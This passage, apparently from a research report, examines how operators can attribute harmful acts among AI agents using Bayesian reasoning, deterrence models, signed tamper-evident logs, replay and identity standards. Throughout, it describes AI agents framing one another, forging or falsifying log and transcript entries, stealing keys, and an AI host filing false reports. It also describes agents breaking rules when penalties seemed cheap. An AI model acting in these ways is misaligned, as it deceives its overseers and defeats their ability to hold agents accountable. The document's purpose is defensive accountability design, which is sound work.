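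Such a record would matter even more if A had stolen a key that belonged only to B. The script and the login would then both point to B, with no inconsistency between them. The company would have to find out which machines had used the key and when, as the British and American agencies did with the Iranian tools.

Turla had to search for the backdoors, which suggested to the agencies that it hadn't put them there. The same inference would be weaker for AI agents, because an agent can lose track of its own work when software condenses its history. If the records showed somebody searching the repository for B's old scripts, the searcher could be A looking for something to copy or B looking for its own files.

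The possibility of a false flag also helps the guilty. Talos warned that a government could deny an accusation by citing other people's mistaken attributions. If B did write the script, it could truthfully say that anyone could have typed its name. The company should treat the name as weak evidence against B, but not as evidence that somebody framed B.

### The false flags nobody has found

Researchers can study only the false flags that failed. As The Cipher Brief points out, a successful false flag doesn't look like one, because people blame whoever it framed. The known cases therefore can't show how common false flags are or how often they work.

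This bias also affects the lesson that forgers make mistakes, because a forger who made none would be missing from the evidence. Olympic Destroyer's makers might have avoided their mistake by copying the header of a Lazarus program built with the same tools as their malware. Kaspersky would then have had much less reason to think the header was false.

Investigators also examine some attacks far more closely than others. Research teams from around the world studied Olympic Destroyer, while Turla's victim in 2012 had one response team. A false flag in a minor incident could go undetected because nobody re-examines the evidence.

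An operator can measure this problem in a way that governments can't, by staging incidents in which it knows which agent acted, putting another agent's name on the work, and counting how often its investigators blame the wrong one. Without such tests, the operator might believe that it always notices a planted name, because it would have recorded each wrong attribution as a solved case.

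## How much should a clue count when it could have been planted?

A clue should count against a suspect only to the extent that it is more likely to appear if the suspect did it than if another agent did, allowing for the chance that the other agent planted it. B's name in the script is strong evidence against B if agents rarely frame each other, but much weaker if they often do.

### Weighing one clue

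Bayes' rule shows how to update a probability when new evidence arrives. The company with the deleted database starts with a prior for each agent, which is the probability that the agent did it before anyone considers the clue. It multiplies each prior by a likelihood, the probability that the clue would appear if that agent were guilty. For B, it then divides the result by the sum of the results for all three agents (the vertical line means "given"):

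P(B | clue) = P(clue | B) × P(B) ÷ [P(clue | A) × P(A) + P(clue | B) × P(B) + P(clue | C) × P(C)]

A clue's weight depends on how its likelihoods under the competing explanations compare, not on how high they are. D'Agostini's *A defense of Columbo* (2010) illustrates this with two kinds of box. One holds only white balls, and the other holds one white ball and twelve black ones. Drawing a white ball favours the first kind by 13 to 1, a ratio called the Bayes factor.

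Suppose each of the three agents has a prior probability of one third of being guilty. A guilty B would leave its own name in the script with probability 0.6. A guilty A or C would plant another agent's name with probability f, choosing between the other two at random, so it would write B's name with probability f/2. The equal priors cancel, so if the script contains B's name, the probability that B did it is 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + f). This is 0.97 if framing is rare, with f at 0.02, but falls to 0.55 if f is 0.5.

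The result also depends on how often a guilty B would leave its own name. If it would do so only 10% of the time and f is 0.5, finding B's name halves the probability that B did it, to 0.17. The name is then evidence against B's guilt, because each rival, if guilty, would be two and a half times as likely as a guilty B to leave it.

| | f = 0.02 | f = 0.2 | f = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty B signs 60% of the time | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
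| Guilty B signs 10% of the time | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

An agent that deleted the database by mistake had no reason to hide its name or plant another agent's, so an accident belongs near the top left of the table and deliberate sabotage near the bottom right. The company therefore needs some idea of whether the act was an accident or sabotage before it can use the name as evidence.

B's name could also appear on another agent's work without any framing. When a clue has several possible explanations under guilt or under innocence, *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2016) multiplies the clue's likelihood under each explanation by that explanation's weight and adds the results. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a guilty rival ran one of B's old scripts without changing the first line. With f at 0.02, this lowers the probability that B did it from 0.97 to 0.83. Honest reuse would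 then weaken the clue more than framing does.

The company could use B's earlier scripts to estimate how often B signs its work. It can't estimate f as easily, because successful framing goes unnoticed. D'Agostini recommends varying an uncertain number within a believable range to see how much the answer changes. Here the answer changes a lot, so the company shouldn't report 0.97 as if it had measured f.

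The priors need evidence too. For attacks by states, *Honing Cyber Attribution* (Canfil, 2016) proposes narrowing the suspects by capacity and incentive before looking at the technical details, partly to avoid false accusations. The company could check which agents were running and had access that night. If C was not running and f is 0.5, the probability that B did it rises from 0.55 to 0.71. But the company can't also raise B's prior because of the name, since that would count the same clue twice.

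### Several clues from one forger

D'Agostini measures the risk of false evidence with a "lie factor", the probability that a witness reports an event if it didn't happen, divided by the probability that they report it if it did. The evidence's Bayes factor can't exceed one divided by the lie factor, however strong the evidence would otherwise be. With a lie factor of 1/100, evidence that would have favoured guilt by a million to one favours it by at most 100 to 1.

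He therefore trusts ten independent clues, each worth 10 to 1, more than a single clue worth ten billion to one. If nobody is lying, the ten together are exactly as strong as the one, but even a small chance of a lie makes the single clue far weaker and barely affects the ten. This reasoning holds only if faking each clue would take a separate lie.

Suppose B's name also appears in the script's author field and in the name of a file the script created. Multiplying the Bayes factors is correct only if the clues are conditionally independent, meaning that once we assume a particular culprit, learning about one clue doesn't change the probability of another. A forger breaks this condition, because an agent that types B's name in one place will probably type it in the others.

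Suppose f is 0.5 and a guilty B leaves each of the three signs independently with probability 0.6. The probability that it leaves all three is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.216. If the company treats the signs as independent for the rivals too, it calculates the probability of seeing all three if a given rival is guilty as 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or about 0.016, and puts the probability that B did it at 0.87. But if a rival that frames B always plants all three signs, the correct figure for each rival is 0.25, and the probability that B did it is 0.30.

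The two extra clues make B slightly less suspect than it was at the start, because a guilty B would often have left one of them out. If B's scripts came from a template that filled in the name everywhere, a guilty B would leave all three clues with probability 0.6. The probability that B is guilty would then be 0.55, the same as for a single clue. Investigators of Olympic Destroyer faced a similar problem, because one forger could have copied several of the clues that pointed to North Korea.

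The company can safely multiply in a clue that the forger couldn't have tampered with. Suppose a network record, stored where no agent can change it, links B's container to the deletion. The record would show this link with probability 0.95 if B did it and 0.01 if a rival did. Together with one name in the script and f at 0.5, the record raises the probability that B did it to 0.99.

In another of D'Agostini's examples, we don't see the ball but hear its colour from a witness who tells the truth five times in six. A report of white then has a Bayes factor of only 3.8, compared with 13 for seeing a white ball ourselves. If a second witness independently reports white after another draw, the probability that the first told the truth rises from 85% to 95%. But if the two witnesses had agreed on a story, the second report would add nothing to the first.

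A judge's verdict can be worthless for the same reason. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) ran a simulated town in which agents from three organisations could report each other's crimes. In one condition, the organisation that hosted the system cheated. It upheld none of the 42 complaints about its own agents. It also filed 55 false reports about innocent agents and declared them all proven. Anyone who treated those 55 verdicts as independent findings would have blamed an innocent agent each time.

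### Pleading that somebody else did it

If the company takes framing seriously, every guilty agent can claim that somebody framed it. Courts have dealt for decades with a similar claim, the "Trojan horse defence", in which the accused blames malware or a hacker. *The Trojan Horse Defense in Cybercrime Cases* (Brenner, Carrier and Henninger, 2004) describes how defendants use it to raise reasonable doubt. Prosecutors can respond, for example, by establishing the defendant's computer expertise. Commenting on two British cases, The Register (2004) pointed out that the defence makes guilt harder to prove, but that a skilled intruder really can plant evidence and leave almost no sign of it.

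B's claim that it was framed should barely affect the company's view on its own. Suppose an innocent B would make this claim 95% of the time and a guilty B 90% of the time. The claim then favours innocence by a factor of only 1.06. The company also shouldn't raise its estimate of f just because B mentioned framing, since that estimate should come from how often agents frame each other.

A specific claim is more useful, because the company can test it. Suppose B says another agent added B's name to the script. If that happened, the edit history would show it with probability 0.9. If B wrote its own name, the history would wrongly suggest another editor with probability 0.05. The company checks and finds no such edit. With f at 0.5, this raises the probability that B did it from 0.55 to 0.92. Finding no edit would be much weaker evidence if a forger could have erased the history.

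Digital investigators have begun to test the defence in this way. *R v F (2025)* (2025) discusses *R v F*, a criminal case in which the defendant blamed hacking. Its author worked with a police investigator to examine the claim and present empirical evidence to the jury. *Formulating propositions in Trojan horse defense cases* (2025) sets out five categories of explanations for how illegal material can get onto a device, including deliberate and unintentional acts by the suspect and acts by other people. The company could likewise list planting, honest reuse and a stolen password as possibilities before it weighs the evidence.

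*Evaluating digital forensic findings in Trojan horse defense cases using Bayesian networks* (2025) combines many findings using diagrams in which arrows run from possible causes to the evidence they would produce. In the company's diagram, "a rival framed B" would have arrows to all three copies of B's name, which would stop an analyst from counting them as three separate clues.

Even a good diagram needs numbers, and a suspect can change them. If B knew that the company treated a signature as a sign of framing, a guilty B could sign its work to look framed.

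### When suspects react to the odds

*Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) uses game theory, the study of choices that depend on what others are likely to do, to model one attacker and one victim. The attacker decides whether to attack, and the victim then decides whether to blame it. The attacker knows whether it is vulnerable, meaning that blame would hurt it, but the victim may not know. Blaming an attacker that isn't vulnerable hurts the victim, and so does doing nothing.

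A victim that doesn't know whether its attacker is vulnerable should blame the attacker if the probability that the attacker is vulnerable exceeds (C − n) ÷ (g + C). C is the loss from blaming an attacker that isn't vulnerable, n is the loss from doing nothing, and g is the gain from blaming a vulnerable attacker. If C is 10, g is 5 and n is 1, the threshold is 0.6. If public anger raises n to 7, the threshold drops to 0.2, although the evidence hasn't changed.

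The game can end with no attack, an attack that the victim tolerates, or an attack followed by blame. An attacker that isn't vulnerable to blame always attacks. A vulnerable one that expects blame attacks only if it would gain more from the attack than it would lose from the blame. Edwards and colleagues conclude that a victim rarely benefits from improving its attribution and does better by reducing the attacker's gain or making blame more painful. Under their conditions, however, better attribution can sometimes deter an attack. An attacker that would lose more from blame than it would gain from attacking may still attack a victim that is too unsure to blame it, but would hold back if the victim became confident.

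This model has only one suspect and excludes a victim that knowingly blames the wrong party. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, instead study several possible attackers and one defender. At most one attacker gets an opportunity to attack, and it weighs the benefit against the added risk of retaliation. The defender then receives a signal that may be a false alarm, miss a real attack or suggest the wrong attacker. The defender gains from retaliating against the guilty party but loses from retaliating against an innocent one, so it retaliates only when it is sure enough of a suspect's guilt.

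In this model, one attacker's aggression encourages the others. If B attacks more often, the defender suspects B more and A less after any attack. A then faces less risk and attacks more often. Despite this feedback, the model has exactly one equilibrium, a situation in which nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour.

Better evidence doesn't always strengthen deterrence:

| Change in the defender's evidence | Effect on deterrence |
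|---|---|
| It detects more attacks and identifies the culprits correctly | Never weakens it |
| It has fewer false alarms | Never weakens it |
| It detects more attacks, and detection is independent of identification | Never weakens it |
| It misses attacks that it would otherwise have detected but not pinned on the culprit | Never weakens it |
| It detects more attacks whose culprits are hard to identify | Can weaken it |
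| It refines a signal that was already strong enough for retaliation | Can weaken it |

Baliga and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which Iran retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure who attacked it. At first, Iran misses a third of Israeli attacks, but any attack that looks Saudi is Saudi. Israel attacks at 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50%. Iran then learns to detect every Israeli attack, but a third of them look Saudi. Iran is no longer sure enough to retaliate when an attack looks Saudi, so Saudi Arabia attacks at every opportunity. Because some Saudi attacks look Israeli, Iran also becomes less sure about attacks that look Israeli. It stops retaliating altogether, and both countries attack whenever they can.

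A very strong clue can also do harm. In a second example, the United States learns to recognise a piece of code that only North Korea uses. Attacks without the code now seem less likely to be North Korea's, so the United States retaliates less often after them. North Korea's attack rate rises from 1/4 to 1/3. The extra evidence would have helped if North Korea had kept attacking at the same rate, and it couldn't have done harm if North Korea hadn't known about it.

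The model also predicts that, other things being equal, forgers will prefer to imitate attackers that are more aggressive or easier to detect, identify or imitate. This undermines the assumption that A and C would choose a name at random. Suppose B was clearing old databases that week, so its prior is 0.6 and the others' are 0.2 each. With f at 0.5 and a random choice of name, the script raises the probability that B did it to 0.78. If forgers always choose the obvious suspect, it rises only to 0.64.

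A defender can deter more attacks by committing in advance to a retaliation policy. The best policy may be harsher in only some cases. In one of the paper's examples, the defender does best by retaliating more often after the strongest signal and never after a weaker one.

### Do these models fit AI agents?

The first half of Baliga and colleagues' feedback follows from Bayes' rule alone. If B misbehaves more often, A becomes less suspect after the next incident, regardless of A's goals. The second half requires A to detect this change and take the risk of retaliation into account, and experiments have produced conflicting results on whether AI agents respond to sanctions in this way.

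In Hyland-Wood and colleagues' town, where every agent ran on a Grok model, sanctions had no visible effect on the agents that received them. In one study, a single agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions, and the median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. This is weak evidence about agents in general, because the main offender's prompt had encouraged it to misbehave. There was some sign that reliable proof affected the other agents. A shared record proved 92% of crime reports, while witnesses alone proved 42%, and crime was lower with the record in four of five paired comparisons. The team was testing a protocol that two of its members had designed.

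A threatened fine can even make agents less obedient. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, 2026) told twelve models to choose a supplier under a rule that required environmental certification. The cheapest certified supplier cost $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one. With no penalty mentioned, Gemini 3 Flash obeyed every time. When the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, it obeyed only 34% of the time. Five models still obeyed every time. The agents that became less obedient seem to have compared the costs of obeying and disobeying, as attackers do in the deterrence models, but only after the prompt mentioned a fine.

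Agents also differed from people in a game where players contribute to a shared pot and can pay to punish one another. The option to punish raised people's final contributions by about 12 tokens (the game's currency) but lowered the agents' by 0.25 to 2.32, according to *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026).

Penalties are more promising when they are part of how an agent learns. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) describes simple pricing programs that learned to collude. Collusion fell towards zero as the penalty in their learning rule increased. But if an operator blamed the wrong agent for an incident and then trained a model on that incident, the training would penalise the wrong behaviour.

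Baliga and colleagues also assume that attackers act separately and don't care what happens to each other, which fits some agents better than others. It is fairly close to the turf war, where the agents had competing tasks. But many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face shared a goal and helped one another, so an agent might not have minded being stopped if it expected another to finish the job. Attackers in the model also know how good the defender's evidence is, whereas an agent may know little about its operator's monitoring.

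Bayes' rule doesn't depend on these assumptions, although its inputs change if agents adapt. The case for retaliating on uncertain evidence depends on them much more. If sanctions don't deter agents, the main benefit of stopping an agent is preventing it from doing further damage.

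## What can signed and tamper-evident logs prove?

A signed, tamper-evident log can prove which key signed a request and that nobody has changed the record of it since. It can't prove that the key's owner chose to make the request, or that the log contains everything that happened.

### Separate keys and an outside recorder

The company with the deleted database could start by replacing its shared service account with a separate key for each of agents A, B and C. The server would then record which key authorised a deletion. Each key has to belong to a single instance, because all three agents run on the same model and would otherwise share a key. It should also expire when the instance's task ends, so that a copy made by agent A last week would no longer work tonight.

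Somebody has to establish which key belongs to which agent, and nobody did this for the agents that signed messages during the Hugging Face attack. The company can do it by creating a key whenever it starts an instance and signing a certificate that ties the key to that instance. It also has to stop agents from obtaining extra identities. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007) point out in their paper on PeerReview, a system for holding networked machines accountable, that a machine caught misbehaving could otherwise escape responsibility by taking a new identity.

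Separate keys don't help much if agents can steal them. In September 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published final guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse (NIST, 2026). The company could also avoid giving B's key to B by having a separate program attach it to requests from B's container. B couldn't leak or lend the key because it would never have seen it.

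The company also needs a recorder that the agents can't control. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026), a proposed design for investigating AI agents, describes the problem as a record "produced by the suspects". If A held the key that signs its own history, it could delete the database, write that it had only listed the tables, and put a valid signature on the false entry. If the agents in the OpenAI incident had signed their falsified transcript entries, the signatures would only have made those entries look more reliable.

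HANSARD places its recorders, called witnesses, at five points an agent must pass through to act. They record each model call, tool use, message to another agent, memory write, and task handover. The witnesses are ordinary programs, so they don't follow instructions in the text they record. They keep their signing keys in a trusted execution environment, a protected area that other software on the machine can't read.

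Recording at one of these points can add little delay. Nian and colleagues report tests of Aegis, a program that intercepts an agent's tool calls before they run, checks them against rules, and signs a record of each. Over 1,000 calls, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of them. A language model typically takes one to 30 seconds to respond. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and raised false alarms on 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Some of these researchers built Aegis, and they haven't shown a complete investigation that uses it.

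Requests from B are harder to forge if B's key signs each one and the recorder's key signs the log entry. If only the recorder signed, anyone who controlled it could invent a request from B. With both signatures, an intruder would need B's key as well, so the company shouldn't store the two keys in the same place.

### Chaining the entries together

Signing entries one by one doesn't reveal whether somebody has removed one. A hash chain addresses this by including the previous entry's hash in the calculation of the next:

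h_i = H(h_{i−1}, entry_i)

Here H is the hash function and h_i is the hash stored with entry i. Suppose entry 500 shows that A ran the script, and A edits the entry to name B instead. The hash of entry 500 then changes, and so does every hash after it. An auditor who kept the original hash of entry 600 would find that the altered log produces a different hash for that entry.

An intruder who can rewrite the whole file can also recalculate all its hashes, so somebody has to keep a later hash where the intruder can't reach it. If A deletes the last 20 entries, the remaining ones still form a valid chain, but an outside copy of the hash and entry number of the original last entry shows that the log used to be longer.

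Nian and colleagues rank logs on four levels of integrity. Each leaves an intruder something to try:

| Level | Protection | What an intruder might still do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Change or delete any entry |
| 1 | Nobody can delete or reorder entries | Change what an entry says |
| 2 | Hashes link the entries | Rewrite the chain, if nobody kept a later hash |
| 3 | The recorder signs entries or batches of them | Steal the signing key and sign false entries |

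Protecting a log after an incident doesn't rule out earlier tampering. If the company signed its server log the morning after the deletion, the signature would show only that nobody had changed the log since then, but A could already have edited it overnight.

An intruder may also steal the recorder's key. If A takes over the recorder at 2:00 a.m. and finds an ordinary signing key, A could rewrite the previous day's entries and sign them again. A log has forward integrity if such an intruder can't change entries from before the break-in without detection. Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee introduced the idea in the late 1990s, and Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey developed a practical scheme soon afterwards.

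The usual method is to change the key constantly. The recorder uses key k_i to calculate an authentication code for entry i, derives the next key by hashing the current one, and then erases the current one:

k_{i+1} = H(k_i)

If A steals key 500, it can calculate key 501 but not key 499, because nobody can feasibly run a good hash function backwards. A trusted machine elsewhere holds the first key, so it can calculate all the others and check every code.

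Forward integrity doesn't protect entries written after a break-in. If A broke in at 2 a.m., an entry from 1:59 that incriminates A would still be reliable, but A could have forged one from 2:01 that blames B. The company may not know when the break-in happened, or therefore which entries to trust.

### Proofs short enough to check

Checking one old entry in a hash chain can require reading every entry after it. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. For a log with four entries, the recorder hashes each entry, hashes the first two results together and the last two together, and then hashes those two results to get the root. To check entry 3 against the signed root, an auditor needs only that entry, the hash of entry 4, and the joint hash of entries 1 and 2. The auditor uses these to recalculate the root and compares it with the signed one.

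Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to this proof. A log with a million entries needs about 20 hashes, because 2^20 is just over a million. At 32 bytes per hash, the proof is about 640 bytes.

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) adapted Merkle trees to logs that keep growing. In a log of 80 million events, the proof for a single event took 3 kilobytes, where a hash chain might have needed 800 megabytes. The paper's prototype logged 1,750 events per second on one processor core, or 10,500 when other hardware handled the signatures. It also handled more than 8,000 audits per second.

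Their tree can also prove that a newer log still contains everything in an older one. Suppose the recorder signs a root for 1,000 entries at midnight and another for 1,200 entries at 8:00 a.m. An auditor can ask for a small set of hashes from which both roots can be computed. If somebody removed entry 990 during the night, the recorder can't supply such a set.

This protection depends on somebody asking for the proofs. Crosby and Wallach assume at least one honest auditor, and stress that tampering goes undetected if nobody examines the log. They also describe how a log can delete old entries under an agreed rule and prove that it deleted nothing else. This is useful for agents' logs, which can contain private customer data that the company isn't supposed to keep forever.

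*Auditable logs?* (Nordberg, 2014) points out that Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs, already uses this kind of tree. The logs record the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, so a website's owner can look for certificates they never requested. The company could keep its agents' actions private and publish only the roots, which don't disclose the entries.

### Different histories for different readers

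A dishonest recorder can keep two logs and show them to different readers, which is called equivocation. It might show the company's insurer a log in which B ran the script and an affected customer one in which A did. Each log could have valid signatures, an unbroken chain and correct proofs, so neither reader can detect the equivocation alone.

Readers can detect a recorder that shows them different logs by comparing the signed roots they received. Two roots for the same number of entries should be identical. If they differ, anyone with the recorder's public key can confirm that the recorder signed both. The comparison takes little effort because readers exchange only roots, and an independent witness can collect and compare the roots for them. In Crosby and Wallach's scheme, whoever adds an event immediately passes the new signed root to auditors. Each root has to reach at least one auditor,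 but the auditors don't all have to check it.

The witness needs to be independent of whoever runs the recorder. Sardianos and colleagues argue that nobody can defeat a colluding recorder within a single organisation's systems. An outside organisation can only make false records show up as inconsistencies. A witness on another server in the same company would therefore add little if one administrator or intruder controlled both machines.

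The conflicting roots prove that the recorder signed two histories, but they don't show who deleted the database or which history is true, if either is. The company would need other evidence for everything after the point where the histories diverge.

### How PeerReview protects an honest machine

PeerReview combines these techniques so that an honest machine can refute false accusations without a trusted central recorder. Although suspects normally shouldn't write the record, each machine can keep its own log because every message leaves signed evidence with another machine. A machine that later changes its log therefore risks being caught.

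Each log is a hash chain, with this formula for entry k:

h_k = H(h_{k−1} || s_k || t_k || H(c_k))

The double bars join the previous hash, the entry's number s_k, its type t_k (such as "sent" or "received") and a hash of its contents c_k.

Suppose A and B each run on a machine with PeerReview, and B's machine sends A's machine a message. B's machine logs the message, then sends it with the previous entry's hash, the new entry's number, and a signature on that number and the new entry's hash. A's machine recalculates the new hash and rejects the message if the signature is invalid. Otherwise it logs that it received the message and returns a signed acknowledgement based on its own log. Each machine now holds the other's signed commitment to an entry and to everything logged before it.

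Exchanging signatures helps when A reports that B told it to run the script and B denies it, because A's machine either has a signature from B's machine or doesn't. The exchange doesn't cover messages that A and B sent each other by another route.

A set of witnesses then checks each machine's log. Other machines forward the commitments it has signed to these witnesses, who regularly ask it for all the entries between the earliest and latest commitments they hold. If the machine has been keeping two logs, it can't supply one chain that fits every commitment, and its signatures prove that it made contradictory commitments.

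The witnesses also check whether the machine followed the rules. They start a reference copy of its software from a saved state, feed it the inputs in the log, and compare its outputs with the logged ones. A difference is evidence that anyone can verify by repeating the run.

A machine that doesn't respond may have misbehaved, or its connection may be slow. Haeberlen and colleagues therefore distinguish a "suspected" machine from an "exposed" one. A machine is no longer suspected once it supplies the missing log entries or acknowledgement. Witnesses can expose a machine only with proof that it misbehaved.

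Under PeerReview's assumptions, no honest machine ever exposes another honest machine or suspects it forever, which is close to non-frameability. This guarantee holds even if all of a machine's witnesses are dishonest, because other machines check the evidence instead of accepting the witnesses' verdict. However, dishonest witnesses could help a guilty machine escape. To catch every fault that affects an honest machine, PeerReview needs at least one honest member in each group made up of a machine and its witnesses. It then offers something resembling completeness of blame, since at least one faulty machine is exposed or permanently suspected, though that machine may be an accomplice of the one that first misbehaved.

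Haeberlen and colleagues tested PeerReview on an email system that stored data across many users' machines. Three faulty machines falsely claimed that a stored item didn't exist. PeerReview exposed them after their first incorrect responses, and the email system then restored the item from backup copies.

The tests also measured the cost on 2007 hardware:

| What they measured | Without PeerReview | With PeerReview |
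|---|---|---|
| Time for a minimal request to a file server | 0.08 milliseconds | 1.6 milliseconds |
| File server capacity, with two witnesses per server | Full | About one third |
| Average traffic per machine in the email system, with five witnesses | 18.0 kilobits per second | 80.5 kilobits per second |

Signatures accounted for most of the delay. During short bursts of requests, the file servers regained nearly all their capacity by postponing audits until they were less busy. If PeerReview has to catch every fault, its message traffic grows with the square of the number of machines, so it works only for systems of up to hundreds of machines. It can handle much larger systems if a small chance of missing a fault is acceptable. The test that led to the Hugging Face attack used tens of thousands of agents, so it would have needed this weaker version.

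PeerReview can't tell whether a machine reports its outside inputs truthfully. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a faulty weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale. PeerReview also checks only whether machines follow the written rules. If the company's rules allowed B to delete databases, B could delete the wrong one without violating them. PeerReview detects a fault only after the fault affects an honest machine. Haeberlen and colleagues say that accountability isn't enough when a fault does irreparable harm, such as deleting every copy of a file.

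### Can anyone replay a language model?

PeerReview's replay works only if the same starting state and inputs always produce the same outputs, but language models normally choose each token partly at random. A recorder can store the seed, the number that starts the random choices, as PeerReview already does for ordinary programs.

Rounding is harder to control because a server usually processes many users' requests together, and the mix of requests can change the order in which it adds numbers. The resulting tiny differences can change one token, and the rest of the answer may then change too. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026), which presents a system for auditing groups of agents, reports that processing requests together prevents exact replay even in serving modes designed to avoid the problem. The system therefore requires fixed model weights, stored seeds, fixed tool versions, and replays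 that run one at a time on an otherwise idle server.

An operator that rents a model from another company usually can't meet these conditions. In that case, Du and Chen use repeated replays instead, and report a confidence interval along with how closely the actions match the original ones. Sardianos and colleagues similarly propose storing the seed, model version and every tool's response, and using many replays when an exact one isn't possible. Storing the tools' responses also makes it possible to test what B would do without deleting a real database again.

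Statistical replay could miss a rare action. If B never ran the script in 100 replays, the true rate could still be as high as about 3% at 95% confidence. An operator with thousands of agents should expect some of them to do things that rarely happen in replays.

Even an exact replay would be a better test of B's record than of its conduct. Haeberlen and colleagues could compare a file server with software known to follow the rules, but there is no reference copy of a language model that makes the right decision every time. If the model responds to B's recorded context by deleting the database, it will do the same in an exact replay. This would confirm that the record is plausible but wouldn't show whether the deletion was acceptable. Replay would be more useful if somebody had changed B's transcript, because the model would probably respond differently to the altered context.

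Replay also requires continued access to the exact model, which the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack didn't have. An operator that deletes or replaces a model after an incident can no longer run this check.

### On whose behalf did the agent act?

If agent A gives agent B a task and B deletes the database, a perfect record of B's request still omits A's part. Each request therefore needs to include a delegation record of who asked for the action and under whose authority.

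In Du and Chen's system, every message includes the hashes of the messages it acts on. B's request to delete the database would cite A's instruction, which would cite an employee's original request. B signs the citation along with the rest of the message, so Du and Chen treat it as an admission that B acted because of A's instruction.

An agent can still give a false reason for its actions. Du and Chen describe an attack in which a dishonest agent does harm only if an innocent agent has sent a certain message, and then cites that message as its reason. The signatures are all valid, and the harm wouldn't have happened without the innocent agent's message. For example, A could wait for B to report that its backup had finished, then delete the database and cite B's report.

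Nian and colleagues propose two measures of how well a log preserves these chains. Attribution completeness is the share of relevant actions for which an investigator can recover the whole chain, from the agent that acted back to the person or program that started the task. Attribution chain depth is the average number of links recovered, counting back from the agent that acted.

Suppose that for each of four actions, an employee instructs A and A instructs B, so the true chain has three links. The log shows the full chain for two actions, two links for another, and only B for the last. Attribution completeness is 2 ÷ 4, or 50%. Chain depth is (3 + 3 + 2 + 1) ÷ 4, or 2.25 links out of three. Averages like this can hide the most important gap, because the action that deleted the database might be the one for which the log shows only B.

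The company can calculate these measures only if it knows the true chains, so it would have to use test tasks it set up itself. Aegis records which agent made a call and some details of its session, but not the full chain behind the call. Nian and colleagues say that recording the whole chain across several agents is an open problem, partly because agent systems record events in different formats. They also note that when several agents jointly cause a result, investigators need to recover a network of influences, since a single chain would omit some of them.

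### Checking which software was running

A key identifies an agent only if the software using it is what the company installed. Remote attestation is a way to check this. Protected hardware hashes a machine's software as the software loads, then signs the hash together with a random number that the checker has just sent. The checker compares the hash with the expected one. The random number prevents a compromised machine from reusing an old answer.

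Attestation would be most useful for checking the recorder. If A replaced the recorder with a version that wrote B's name on A's actions, the hash would change the next time the machine loaded it. The company could also require a successful check before issuing a key to a new agent instance.

Attestation would be less useful for distinguishing A, B and C, because they run the same model and perhaps identical software, so their hashes could be the same. It also doesn't normally cover the text that an agent reads while working. B could pass the check at midnight and follow a malicious note at 1:00 a.m. without any change to its software.

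Haeberlen and colleagues note that the method also needs special hardware, a trusted operating system and a way to certify both hardware and software. Some commercial products now combine software and hardware checks. *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026) describes a platform that controls agents while they run and offers optional hardware monitoring.

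### Agent identity standards in 2026

The standards for giving software an identity are well established, but nobody has settled how to apply them to AI agents. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, set out a possible NIST project to demonstrate this. They were considering several existing standards, which the company could use as follows:

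| Standard | What it does | Possible use with A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE, with its software SPIRE | Issues cryptographic identities to running programs | Give each instance its own identity |
| OAuth | Issues tokens that grant limited access | Let B read the database but not delete it |
| OpenID Connect | Passes on proof of who has logged in | Link B's session to an employee |
| SCIM | Creates, updates and removes identities across systems | Cancel B's identity everywhere when its task ends |
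| NGAC | Applies access rules based on attributes of users and data | Allow deletions only in test databases |

Booth and colleagues ask whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for one task, how to issue and revoke its keys, and how to show that it acts on a person's behalf. They also ask how agents can log their "actions and intent" in a tamper-proof way. Intent is much harder to log than actions, because a recorder can observe a deletion but can only log the reason the agent gives for it. Sardianos and colleagues would keep an agent's explanation on file but wouldn't count it as evidence of what caused the act.

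NIST launched a wider AI Agent Standards Initiative on February 17 (National Law Review, *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative*, 2026). In August, its staff published *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026), on why agents need a strong identity foundation, and in October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). The February paper drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, 2026). The demonstration project was still being planned in November.

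In August, US intelligence official Doug Cossa said that the government, too, had no unified system across agencies for establishing AI agents' identity, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). Sardianos and colleagues say that no identity standard in production use traces an agent's authority back to the person who originally granted it.

NIST's project would initially cover agents that an organisation runs itself, not outside agents from untrusted sources. It could therefore help the company tell A from B, but wouldn't have helped Hugging Face identify the agents that attacked it.

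### What a valid record leaves open

Suppose the company had done all this before the deletion, and the log contains a valid request with B's signature. Suppose also that the three agents start out equally suspect, that a guilty B would always use its own key, and that either rival, if guilty, would manage to use B's key 5% of the time. The probability that B's instance made the request is then 1 ÷ (1 + 0.05 + 0.05), or 0.91. If that 5% were 1%, the probability would be 0.98. Stronger cryptography wouldn't improve either figure, because it makes signatures harder to forge, and the remaining doubt is whether a rival stole B's key.

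Du and Chen explicitly assume that nobody ever steals a key, and their guarantees about who did what don't hold without that assumption. Even if B used its own key, another agent may have given it the false information that led to the deletion.

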